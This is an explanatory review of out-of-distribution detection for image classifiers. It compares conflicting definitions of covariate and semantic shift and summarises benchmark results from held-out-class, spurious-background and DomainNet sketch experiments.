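# Covariate shift, semantic shift and near versus far out-of-distribution data: definitions and benchmarks

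## What covariate shift, semantic shift and out-of-distribution mean

In machine learning, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data in a way that should stop the model from answering as usual. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but by default it will label it as a dish. The survey dates the term to 2017 and gives autonomous driving as a typical use, where a car that meets an object unlike anything in its training data should warn the driver and hand over control.

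An input can differ from the training data in two ways that call for opposite responses. In covariate shift, the class is familiar but the input looks different, as when a dog classifier is given a pencil drawing of a dog. Most researchers want the classifier to still answer "dog". In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the classifier doesn't know, such as a fox, and they want the classifier to flag it. An unknown class is near or far out-of-distribution (OOD) depending on how closely it resembles the known classes, so foxes are near to dogs and house numbers are far. In a benchmark, in-distribution (ID) data are those its makers want the model to accept, and OOD data are those they want it to flag.

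"Distribution" and "covariate shift" are statistical terms with exact meanings. OOD research uses them more loosely, and the definitions in recent papers contradict one another. Benchmark results depend on which definition is used, as a small calculation shows.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

The list of classes is the classifier's label set. A classifier of dogs and cats has a label set with two members. For an image x the network computes one number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

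p(class i | x) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities over the label set add up to one, so no probability is left for "neither". A photograph of a fox might be classified as 85% dog and 15% cat. According to Yang and colleagues, the field grew out of the observation that deep networks are often overconfident about such inputs.

A detector therefore adds an OOD score S(x), a number that should be high for unusual inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a popular collection of benchmarks, defines a rule that flags x if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise, where the threshold λ depends on the case. Experiments often use three kinds of score. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline since 2017, is the model's probability for its top class. A low value suggests an unusual input, so 1 − MSP can serve as S. The energy score, −log Σ_j exp(z_j), is computed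 from the raw logits z_j and rises when none of them is large. Feature-distance scores measure how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of the training images, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data in each direction.

Suppose a detector scores twenty ID pictures of dogs and cats. Ten get 0.05, nine get 0.30, and the last, a pencil drawing of a dog, gets 0.60. Five OOD pictures of other things get 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.90. The first common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The five OOD pictures outscore 10, 10, 19, 19 and 20 of the ID pictures, which is 78 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

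AUROC needs no threshold, while FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs. We can set λ to 0.35 to accept nineteen of the twenty known pictures. Two of the five unknown pictures also score below 0.35, so they are accepted too, and FPR95 is 40%.

FPR95 has two versions. In the one above, the ID inputs are the "positives", as in Yang and colleagues' calculation. Zhang and colleagues count the OOD inputs as positives. Taken literally, FPR95 then means the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the toy case, the detector must catch all five OOD inputs, which requires lowering λ to 0.10 and flags ten of the twenty dogs and cats. FPR95 is then 50% instead of 40% for the same detector and pictures. AUROC is the same under both conventions, which is one reason to prefer it when comparing papers.

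AUROC does depend on which pictures count as ID and which as OOD, though. If we decide that the pencil drawing of a dog should be flagged, and move it from ID to OOD, 96 of 114 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC rises from 78% to 84%, although the model and its scores haven't changed.

### Covariate shift in statistics

A covariate is an input variable used to predict something else. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed covariate is distributed differently than in the whole population. If q0(x) is the density of x in the observed data and q1(x) is its density where the predictions must hold, covariate shift means that q0(x) ≠ q1(x).

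That sentence mentions only x. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives the full definition, in which the input distribution changes but the conditional distribution p(y|x) of the output given the input stays the same. In an example from Amos Storkey's chapter, x is a person's recent smoking habits and y is the occurrence of lung cancer within five years. A smoking ban changes how common the various habits are, but not the risk that goes with a given habit (leaving passive smoking aside, as Storkey does).

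When p(y|x) is fixed, a change in p(x) need not matter if the model is correct, but it can matter if the model is too simple for the data. For example, the best straight line through a curved cloud of points depends on where most of the points lie, so a line that fits the crowded part of the training data may fit poorly where the test data are. Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by the ratio q1(x)/q0(x), so that examples typical of the target population count for more. As the sample grows, this weighting is optimal for a misspecified model, while the ordinary unweighted fit is optimal for a correct one. The method requires some training examples in the region of interest, so it cannot help where q0(x) is zero. This requirement becomes important with images.

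The tidy definition was never universal, even among people who worked on the subject. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the versions in circulation. Some authors meant any change in the data distribution. Others required p(y|x) to stay fixed. One pair of authors defined covariate shift by a *change* in the probability of y given x, which is the reverse, and another paper contained two definitions that were not equivalent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed to settle the matter with three terms:

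- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not.
- **Prior probability shift:** P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not.
- **Concept shift:** the relation between x and y itself changes, while P(x), or in some problems P(y), stays put.

They added a causal condition that later authors mostly dropped. In their scheme, covariate shift occurs only where the inputs determine the class, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Where the class produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, the corresponding change is called prior probability shift. A dog photograph is hard to place in this scheme because the dog caused the pixels, but an annotator chose the label by looking at them. If the dog's class is treated as the cause, covariate shift in pictures of dogs would be impossible by definition.

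Storkey's chapter has a category that fits drawings better, which he calls domain shift. The data are x = f(x0), where x0 is an underlying quantity that isn't observed directly and the map f can differ between training and use. His examples include prices under inflation and photographs from cameras with different calibration. A sketch of a dog fits this description because the animal is the same and the means of recording it has changed. OOD researchers, however, adopted the older name, covariate shift.

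### What OOD research made of it

In OOD detection, covariate shift has come to mean a change in how an input looks or reads that doesn't change its correct label. Yang and colleagues include style changes, domain changes and adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to fool a model). Researchers judge whether the label is unchanged by asking whether a person would still give the picture the same name, without estimating P(y|x) to check that it stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still in the label set, so the classifier should recognise it.

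Yang and colleagues define semantic shift through the labels alone. If Y_ID is the label set, then Y_OOD is every label outside it, {y : y ∉ Y_ID}. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Y_ID holds airplane, bird, truck and seven more, and Y_OOD holds all other labels, such as apple and mountain. The two sets cannot overlap, and they warn benchmark builders to make sure of this.

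Yang and colleagues describe applications in which a model should not accept familiar classes in unfamiliar form. They define out-of-distribution detection more broadly, as detecting inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Developers of a medical image classifier may want it to answer only for scans exactly like those it trained on, and a game-playing system may be useless outside its own environment. In such applications, a change in P(x) is reason enough to reject an input. They add that semantic shift is the mainstream target, and that detecting covariate shift remains controversial because other research tries to make models handle the same inputs.

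### Dogs, cats and foxes

One example is enough to show where the statistical terms and the OOD terms part. The training data are photographs, half of dogs and half of cats. There are three test sets:

- Test A has dogs and cats in equal numbers, all of them as sketches.
- Test B has photographs only, 90% of dogs and 10% of cats.
- Test C has photographs of dogs, cats and foxes, a third each.

The input distribution P(x) changes in all three tests, so a change in P(x) does not distinguish them. In A, the training data are all photographs and the test data are all sketches. In C, a third of the probability has moved to pictures of foxes. In B, P(x) = P(x|dog)P(dog) + P(x|cat)P(cat), and P(dog) and P(cat) have changed from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, so each dog photograph has become more probable and each cat photograph less probable.

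P(y) is a better test, but it doesn't separate B from C. It stays at half and half in A and changes in C, where a class with probability zero in training now has probability one third. But it also changes in B, which contains no new class. A detector that flagged the dogs in B just because they had become more common would be useless.

The statistical definition relies on P(y|x), which stays the same in test B for clear photographs but can change for unclear ones. A clear photograph of a dog shows a dog with probability one in both training and test B. A close-up of dark fur, for example, might turn up equally often among dog photographs and cat photographs. The chance that it shows a dog is then 50% in training and, by Bayes's rule, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, in test B. B is therefore prior probability shift in the sense of Moreno-Torres and colleagues. If there are no unclear photographs,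 B also satisfies their equations for covariate shift, leaving aside their causal condition. When the new proportions are known, Storkey's remedy is to put them into Bayes's rule in place of the old ones, which requires no detector.

For the sketches in A, P(y|x) in training is the probability of a sketch together with its label, divided by the probability of the sketch. Both are zero, so P(y|x) is undefined, and there is no way to confirm from the training data that it "remains unchanged". It is also undefined for any fox photograph in C that resembles nothing in the training set. If a fox looks just like some of the training dogs, the training value is defined but wrong, because it gives "dog" a probability of one.

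If we take P(y|x) to exist apart from any data, as the answer a competent person would give to the picture, then test A is covariate shift. But this reading makes the definition much weaker than it was in survey statistics, because a fixed P(y|x) doesn't help in places where no one has sampled it. Shai Ben-David gives an extreme example in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule about the hundredth decimal digit decides whether the label is 1 or 0. The training set contains only numbers with label 1, and the test set only numbers with label 0. This is covariate shift because the labelling rule never changes, yet a predictor that always answers 1 is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. A simple check of the inputs would not detect the shift, since no cut-off point between 0 and 1 separates the training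 numbers from the test numbers.

Tests A and C are therefore alike in the way that matters to a statistician, because the unfamiliar pictures in both lie where the training data give no guidance. A drawn dog differs from a photographed fox in that the list includes the word "dog" but not "fox".

### Recent definitions that conflict

Most papers still define semantic shift with a formula, but not the same one. Yang and colleagues use P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), a change in how the labels are distributed, and add in words that OOD labels must not overlap with training labels. Only this added condition excludes test B. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) also starts from P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), but builds the condition into the definition by requiring a change "to the extent that new classes appear". It defines covariate shift as P(X) ≠ P′(X), and again the definition depends on added wording, which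 says that known classes appear and their visual characteristics differ.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and label, whether or not P(X) also changes. Its example is a dog-and-cat classifier that is shown a fox. The formula does not fit this example very well, because a fox unlike any training picture has no P(Y|X) in training that could change. The formula also covers cases with no new class, such as when people start using an old label differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call that concept shift, a term Tamang and colleagues treat as synonymous with semantic shift.

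*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats label shift and concept shift as separate subtypes of semantic shift. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, which the paper illustrates with a third class joining two old ones. In concept shift, p(x) stays the same and the labelling changes. Test B fits the definition of label shift exactly, although it has no new class. Test C fits it only loosely, because the training data had no foxes, and so no p(x|y) for them that could stay the same. The paper also counts it as semantic shift when objects appear in a new orientation because the camera angle changed. Almost everyone else in this literature would call that covariate shift.

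*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) proposes definitions of semantic and covariate shift that don't use class names. A low-pass filter blurs each image, leaving the low-frequency part, x_L, which holds the broad areas of light and colour. What the filter removes, x_H = x − x_L, holds fine edges, grain and noise. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of x_L while the distribution of x_H *given* x_L stays about the same. In covariate shift within a domain, the distribution of x_H given x_L changes while the distribution of x_L stays about the same.

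The definitions of Viviers and colleagues let one measure both quantities from images alone. They also suit the group's purpose of catching faults in cameras and scanners, which appear as covariate shift. As a general account of meaning, they are clearly incomplete. A photograph taken at dusk differs from one of the same scene in daylight mostly in broad areas of light, so a darker set of dog pictures would wrongly count as semantic shift. Sketches change both parts at once and satisfy neither formula. Viviers and colleagues put sketches in a separate category, domain covariate shift, which their equations do not address.

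Applied to the three tests, the definitions of semantic shift give these answers:

| Semantic shift is ... | A: sketches | B: 90% dogs | C: foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a change in P(Y) (formula of Yang and colleagues) | no | yes | yes |
| a change in P(Y) that brings new classes (Humblot-Renaux and colleagues) | no | no | yes |
| a change in P(Y given X) (Tamang and colleagues) | undefined | only for unclear photographs | only for foxes that resemble training animals |
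| label shift or concept shift (Hodge and colleagues) | no | yes | yes, by their illustration |
| a change in low frequencies only (Viviers and colleagues) | no, both parts change | yes | yes, if the fine detail behaves as before |

Only the second row matches what OOD benchmarks do in practice. Its formula is also the least informative, because a new class already implies that P(Y) has changed.

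### Does OpenOOD's own definition make sketches OOD?

Zhang and colleagues noticed that earlier work, including the theoretical papers, had never defined out-of-distribution data, so they proposed a definition. Let D_ID be a reference distribution over pairs of an input and its label. Another distribution D_OOD is out-of-distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every ε > 0, some region of pairs holds more than δ of the probability of D_OOD and less than ε of the probability of D_ID.

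A probability smaller than every positive number is zero, and because δ can be arbitrarily close to 1, the regions together cover all of D_OOD. Definition 1 therefore requires that the two distributions do not overlap, meaning that some set of pairs has probability one under D_OOD and zero under D_ID. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car and an animal dataset. A car image labeled "car" has probability zero under the animal dataset's distribution, so cars are OOD.

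Test B correctly counts as in-distribution under this definition, because all its photographs come from regions where the training data have some probability. Test C as a whole is not OOD either, because two thirds of it are ordinary dogs and cats, and no region that excludes them can hold, say, 90% of the test. The foxes taken by themselves are OOD. The definition therefore applies to separate collections, which is how benchmarks are built, but does not apply to a single picture or a mixed stream.

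For the sketches, let D_ID be the distribution of the training photographs, and let the region be all sketches with any label. This region contains all of test A and none of the training data, so both conditions hold for every δ and every ε, and the drawn dogs and cats are out-of-distribution. Yet Zhang and colleagues state in the same part of the paper that images with covariate shift "are still in-distribution", because their labels belong to Y_ID. They later argue that a person who sorts dogs from cars would not mark an altered picture of a dog as unknown. They also argue that a classifier usually abstains on whatever the detector flags, so flagging such pictures throws away correct answers.

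The conflict affects the objective that they build on the definition. Their open space risk is the OOD share of everything the detector accepts, counting D_ID and D_OOD with equal weight. If sketches are D_OOD, a detector that accepts all photographs and all sketches has a risk of 1/(1 + 1), or one half, while a detector that rejects every sketch has a risk of zero. The objective would therefore reward rejecting sketches, which they call "not ideal".

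Reading D_ID more broadly removes the contradiction. The definition refers to a distribution "that is considered in-distribution", which need not be the distribution of the training set. It could be all pictures of dogs and cats in any style, of which the training photographs are an unrepresentative sample. Sketches would then be in-distribution. But this reading conflicts with the explanation Zhang and colleagues give for their definition, that a model *trained on* the reference distribution cannot be expected to predict where that distribution has almost no probability. If the training set had neither sketches nor foxes, this is as much a reason to worry about sketches as about foxes.

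The narrow reading is also brittle. If one training picture in a thousand came from the same pool of sketches as test A, every region that covered those sketches would have some ID probability. The whole test would then switch from OOD to not OOD, even if the model had barely changed.

The definition agrees with the benchmarks if we apply it only to the labels and ignore x. Data are then OOD if their labels have probability zero in the reference distribution. Foxes are OOD, sketches of dogs are in-distribution, and a higher proportion of dogs makes no difference. This is the set Y_OOD again, stated in terms of probability, so whether a picture is OOD depends on who wrote the list of labels and how they would label that picture.

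## Held-out categories and the argument that the task decides what is semantic

If the label set determines which pictures are unknown, a benchmark should test whether a detector can identify pictures whose labels are outside that set. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued that the standard benchmarks of the time tested something easier, and proposed withholding classes from a single dataset instead. They also argued that one must specify the task before deciding which changes are semantic.

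### Recognising the dataset instead of the object

The standard benchmarks treated whole datasets as OOD. Researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, whose images each show an object in the foreground, and tested it on random noise, house numbers (SVHN), scenes (LSUN and iSUN) or other objects (TinyImageNet). Several of these test sets come from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector. Its test images are larger photographs cropped or shrunk to CIFAR's size.

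Ahmed and Courville point out that simple pixel statistics are enough to tell noise, house numbers and scenes from CIFAR-10 images. Every dataset also carries traces of how people collected and selected its images, and a detector can learn to recognise those traces without knowing what any picture shows. This applies even to TinyImageNet, which seems a fairer choice because it also shows objects. Rising scores might therefore mean only that detectors were getting better at telling datasets apart. TinyImageNet also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so some of the objects treated as unknown belonged to known classes.

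To find out how little information a detector needs, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time. This model captures which pixel values are common but nothing about shapes, and it flags images whose values are unlikely. The table gives its average precision. Random guessing would give an average precision equal to the proportion of OOD images in the test set, which is about half in the older benchmarks and a tenth when one of CIFAR-10's ten classes is held out.

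| OOD images | Average precision | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% | about 50% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03% | about 50% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% | about 50% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.77% | about 50% |
| iSUN, resized | 99.21% | about 47% |
| One CIFAR-10 class held out, mean of ten | 11.17% | 10% |

The one failure among the older tests, on cropped LSUN, does not show that the benchmark is a good one. Most of the cropped images are patches of uniform colour and texture, with pixel values that are also common in CIFAR-10. Measuring the amount of edge in each image gave about 87.5% on this test.

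Later work traced part of the problem to resizing. *CSI* (2020) found that faulty image processing had left artificial noise in the resized LSUN and ImageNet test sets, and that a simple statistic could detect it. The same statistic failed on properly resized images. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compared several ways of shrinking the same LSUN pictures and found that detectors' results varied widely with the method. Detectors made unusually few errors on images shrunk with nearest-neighbour interpolation, the crudest method.

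Large modern collections have the same weakness. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) trained networks to identify which collection an image came from. It then shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original, which contains little except damage from resizing. Three networks identified the correct collection 88% to 89% of the time from these differences, compared with 84% to 87% from the normal images.

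### A kitchen with a bed in it

Like most researchers, Ahmed and Courville want a detector to ignore covariate shift, such as a new camera or heavier image compression. Some benchmarks do count a change of style as OOD, including the tests with DomainNet's sketches discussed later. If a detector should ignore covariate shift, we still need to decide which differences it should react to.

They argue that the task, or what they call the context, decides what is semantic. Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a bed in the middle. For a model that classifies scenes, the picture is anomalous, because what matters in a scene is which things appear together. For a model that recognises objects, the strange surroundings shouldn't lower its confidence that the bed is a bed. If they did, they argue, the model would be biased, because it would be relying on beds being in bedrooms. The same photograph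 can be OOD for one model and in-distribution for another. Similarly, a new breed of dog is an unknown class for a classifier of breeds but not for one that separates dogs from vehicles.

This notion of "semantic" is broader than the label set. A scene classifier probably has "kitchen" among its labels, and many people would still call the room in the picture a kitchen. The picture would then be in-distribution by label alone, but Ahmed and Courville call it anomalous.

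The liger, a cross between a lion and a tiger, is another case that a list of labels handles badly. If the training data contain only lions and tigers, Ahmed and Courville want the classifier to give each class a probability of 50% for a liger. With two classes, the top probability can't be lower than that, so the MSP baseline would give the liger the highest possible anomaly score. With eight more animals on the list, the minimum would be 10%, and the same 50/50 split might pass as ordinary uncertainty. Pictures of such mixtures are hard to collect, so Ahmed and Courville built their object recognition benchmarks from whole classes that the classifier had never seen, and these benchmarks therefore still depend on the label set.

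### Holding out one class at a time

The intended uses include detecting a new species in an app for naturalists or an unfamiliar disease in a diagnostic tool. In such cases, anomalies are rare, missing one is worse than raising a false alarm, and developers have no examples of them to train on.

Ahmed and Courville trained a classifier on nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and tested whether it could pick out pictures of the tenth from among new pictures of the nine. They repeated this with each class held out in turn, and did the same with STL-10, another collection with ten classes of objects. A few earlier papers had used this design without arguing for it. Ahmed and Courville preferred it to a single fixed split, which might happen to suit one detector.

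For finer distinctions, they chose five groups from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: hound breeds, cars, colubrid snakes, spiders and fungi. After inspecting the images by hand, they rejected beetles because "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" overlapped in some cases.

Known images far outnumber unknown ones in these tests, which is why Ahmed and Courville did not report AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. Average precision lowers the threshold step by step and adds up the precision at each step k, weighted by the gain in recall:

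average precision = Σ_k precision_k × (recall_k − recall_{k−1})

The toy detector of the previous section, whose AUROC was 78%, has an average precision of 61%. If there were ten times as many known pictures with the same spread of scores, AUROC would still be 78%, but average precision would fall to 30%, because there would be ten times as many false alarms at every threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that the average precision of random guessing changes with the share of anomalies, which makes results from different tests hard to compare. The review recommends reporting both measures when neither precision nor the false alarm rate clearly matters more.

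On CIFAR-10, MSP reached an average precision of 34.9% and ODIN 36.6%, although the classifiers named about 96% of the known images correctly. MSP did best when deer were missing (49.1%) and worst when automobiles were (14.1%), perhaps because trucks were still on the list. On STL-10 the averages were 21.1% and 22.3%. Guessing would score about 10% on both. The ImageNet groups were at least as hard:

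| Group | Classes | Training images | Test images | Guessing | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 14,864 | 600 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Cars | 10 | 13,000 | 500 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11,700 | 450 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Spiders | 6 | 7,800 | 300 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Fungi | 6 | 7,800 | 300 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

Only the scores for fungi are far above chance in absolute terms. When ambulances were the held-out car category, MSP scored 11.1% and ODIN 9.5%, so neither method could detect them.

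Training the network to also predict how far an image had been rotated raised MSP's average precision on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 40.2%. On the ImageNet groups, the gains were mostly within two points. Ahmed and Courville also warn that higher accuracy need not bring better detection. In their example, hiding part of each training image raised accuracy from 96.03% to 96.27%, while average precision fell from 34.92% to 34.41%. That drop is no larger than the variation between their training runs, so it is weak evidence for the warning. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that accuracy and detection usually improve together, with a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC across common held-out-class tests.

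### Unknown objects on familiar backgrounds

Holding out a class removes the differences between datasets, but classes within one dataset also differ in ways unrelated to the object. Ahmed and Courville mention that ringneck snakes are so small that people usually photograph them in their hands, and that race cars mostly appear on race tracks. If race cars are held out, a detector could flag them because of the track. It is more dangerous for a detector to miss an unfamiliar object because the background is familiar.

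Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied that mistake in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They divide an image's features into invariant ones, which make a bird a waterbird, and environmental ones, such as the water behind it. A "spurious" OOD image, such as a boat on water, has a familiar environment but not the invariant features of any known class. A "non-spurious" one, such as a cat indoors, has neither. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the same distinction for a classifier of dogs, wolves and foxes, where a cat on grass is spurious and a cat on a laptop is non-spurious.

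Their main experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds. They set the share r of training birds that appear on the matching background to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.5 the background carries no information about the bird. The spurious OOD images were landscapes of water and land without the birds, and the non-spurious ones came from SVHN, LSUN and iSUN. With the energy score, FPR95 (here the share of OOD images wrongly accepted) was:

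| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes (spurious) | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| SVHN | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation in training severely harms detection. The landscape results are too weak to support that claim, because the standard deviation over four runs was about 12 points and the results did not change between correlations of 0.7 and 0.9. The landscapes were already hard to detect at 0.5, where the background was useless for telling the birds apart, so a shared background is a problem even without a misleading correlation. The trend was clearer in a simpler test with the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds and other digits on the same colours as OOD, where FPR95 rose from 5.4% to 30.5% as the link between digit and colour grew stronger.

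The classifiers' predictions are consistent with this explanation. On average, they labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In another experiment, a model learned to distinguish grey hair from other hair in portraits where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. It then classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

A short calculation explains how an image with no known object can get a confident answer. Ming and colleagues assume two classes with Gaussian features and a classifier that uses both the object and the background. If the object's features favour neither class, they drop out, and the probability of the first class becomes

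p = σ(2βb + log(η/(1 − η)))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), b is the strength of the background cue, β is a positive constant and η is the share of the first class in training. With equal classes and 2βb = 3, the classifier is 95% sure. A strong enough background can push p as close to 1 as one likes.

Distances between internal features helped much more with foreign datasets than with landscapes. At r = 0.7, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance cut the average FPR95 for SVHN, LSUN and iSUN from 47.5% to 0.8%, but cut it only from 74.7% to 69.4% for landscapes. Ming and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the features hold useful information. That result would also be expected if the distance picks up the dataset quirks that Ahmed and Courville criticised. The coloured digits are an exception, since the same change cut FPR95 for digits on familiar colours from 43.0% to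 15.0%.

Spurious OOD images are near the training data in a different sense than foxes are near dogs. A picture of a boat resembles a picture of a waterbird only because both contain water.

### Too few classes, and an artificial task?

Splitting one dataset has a drawback that is easiest to see in open-set recognition, where a classifier must both sort known classes and reject new ones. *OpenOOD* (2022) lists the usual splits, including six known classes and four new ones for CIFAR-10, and 20 known and 180 new for TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues doubt that so few classes can teach a model what a class is. In one common test, a model learns airplanes, cars, ships and trucks and must then reject bees, porcupines and babies. The training data doesn't specify which kind of difference makes a new class, and the model may be reacting to low-level differences between the images. *Large-Scale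 Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) adds that methods tested on ten classes may not work with more. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* argues that a withheld class may be a poor stand-in for real anomalies, which can be as simple as noise.

Larger tests can address the objection about numbers. Palechor and colleagues built ImageNet tests with up to 151 known classes. Vaze and colleagues built tests from images of birds, cars and aircraft, in which all the classes are variants of the same kind of thing, and used labelled attributes such as bill shape to sort the withheld classes by difficulty. With 100 known bird species, their detector's AUROC was 88.3% for the easy unknown species and 79.3% for the harder ones. *SmoothOperator* (2026) still uses these tests.

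It is harder to deny that a withheld class is artificial, but known and unknown images then come from the same collection, so they share most quirks of camera, compression and selection, unlike images from a pair of datasets. The pixel model's fall from 99% to 11% is the best evidence that holding these quirks constant matters. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) had already recommended reusing classification data for the related reason that such data keep the peculiarities of a real application.

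Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give further support. They withheld a random quarter of the classes from datasets of facial expressions, cars and food. They present the test as new, though it is similar to Ahmed and Courville's, with more classes withheld. MSP, which uses a classifier trained with labels, had an AUROC of 70.8% on faces and 69.2% on cars. Detectors that learned from the same images without labels scored between 46% and 55%, about the same as guessing, although such detectors do well when the OOD images come from a very different dataset. The same face can appear with a known and an unknown expression, so features that identify the person don't help with this task, though they would if the task were to recognise people.

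## Photographs and sketches in DomainNet: separating the two shifts

Withholding some of a dataset's classes from training changes the objects in the test images but not their style. To compare semantic shift with covariate shift, a benchmark also needs familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) built such a test from DomainNet, which contains the same classes as photographs, sketches and other kinds of image.

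### One class list, several styles

*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, a dataset for research on adapting models from one style to another. It has about 600,000 images of 345 classes in six domains: photographs (called "real"), sketches, paintings, clipart, infographics, and quick drawings by players of the game "Quick, Draw!". For all but the quick drawings, the researchers searched the web for a class name together with a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting". Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing wrong results, and an image stayed in only if two of them agreed on it. This left about 423,500 of the 1.2 million images.

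Hsu and colleagues used the four domains that had class labels at the time: photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. They cut the numbered class list into two halves, A (173 classes) and B (172 classes), and trained a classifier only on photographs of A. Its accuracy on new photographs of A was 73.6%. Those photographs are ID, and everything else is OOD:

| | Classes in A (known) | Classes in B (unknown) |
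|---|---|---|
| **Photographs** | real-A: ID | real-B: semantic shift only |
| **Sketches** | sketch-A: non-semantic shift only | sketch-B: both shifts |

"Non-semantic shift" is their name for what most of this literature calls covariate shift. The real-B cell is a held-out-class test like Ahmed and Courville's, but with half the classes withheld at once. The split follows the class numbering, so it does not control how closely the classes in B resemble those in A.

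### Which shift is hardest to detect?

Hsu and colleagues compared four scores. Besides MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, they tested ODIN, which flattens the softmax probabilities and nudges each image towards higher confidence before scoring it. The fourth, DeConf-C, is their own. It starts from the observation that a classifier's probabilities silently assume that the input is ID:

p(class | ID, x) = p(class and ID | x) / p(ID | x)

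If an odd input has only a 10% chance of being ID, and a 9% chance of being an ID dog, the classifier still reports 0.09/0.10, or 90% dog. DeConf-C therefore builds each logit as a fraction, h_i(x)/g(x), in the hope that the two parts will learn to behave like the numerator and denominator above. It then scores the image by its largest h_i, which measures how well the image's features line up with a class. None of the four scores used OOD examples for training or tuning. Their AUROC against real-A was:

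| OOD images | Shift | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real-B | semantic | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| sketch-A | non-semantic | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| sketch-B | both | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| infograph-A | non-semantic | 79.6% | 82.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| infograph-B | both | 82.1% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90.9% |
| quickdraw-A | non-semantic | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
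| quickdraw-B | both | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that semantic shift alone is the hardest to detect, then non-semantic shift, and that the two together are the easiest. The gap between real-B and sketch-A is wide for ODIN and DeConf-C but very small for MSP.

DeConf-C's lead over MSP comes from detecting changes in style. It beats MSP by nine points on sketch-A but loses to it by five on real-B. At the threshold that accepts 95% of real-A, DeConf-C flags 37.5% of the sketches of known classes but only 14.0% of the photographs of unknown ones, while MSP flags 20.1% and 15.3%. MSP is therefore the better choice here for flagging new classes while accepting sketches of known ones, although DeConf-C beat it on every older test with CIFAR-10 as ID, mostly by wide margins. Those tests used other datasets and noise, which change class and appearance together, so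 they could not show whether a method was detecting new classes or a new appearance.

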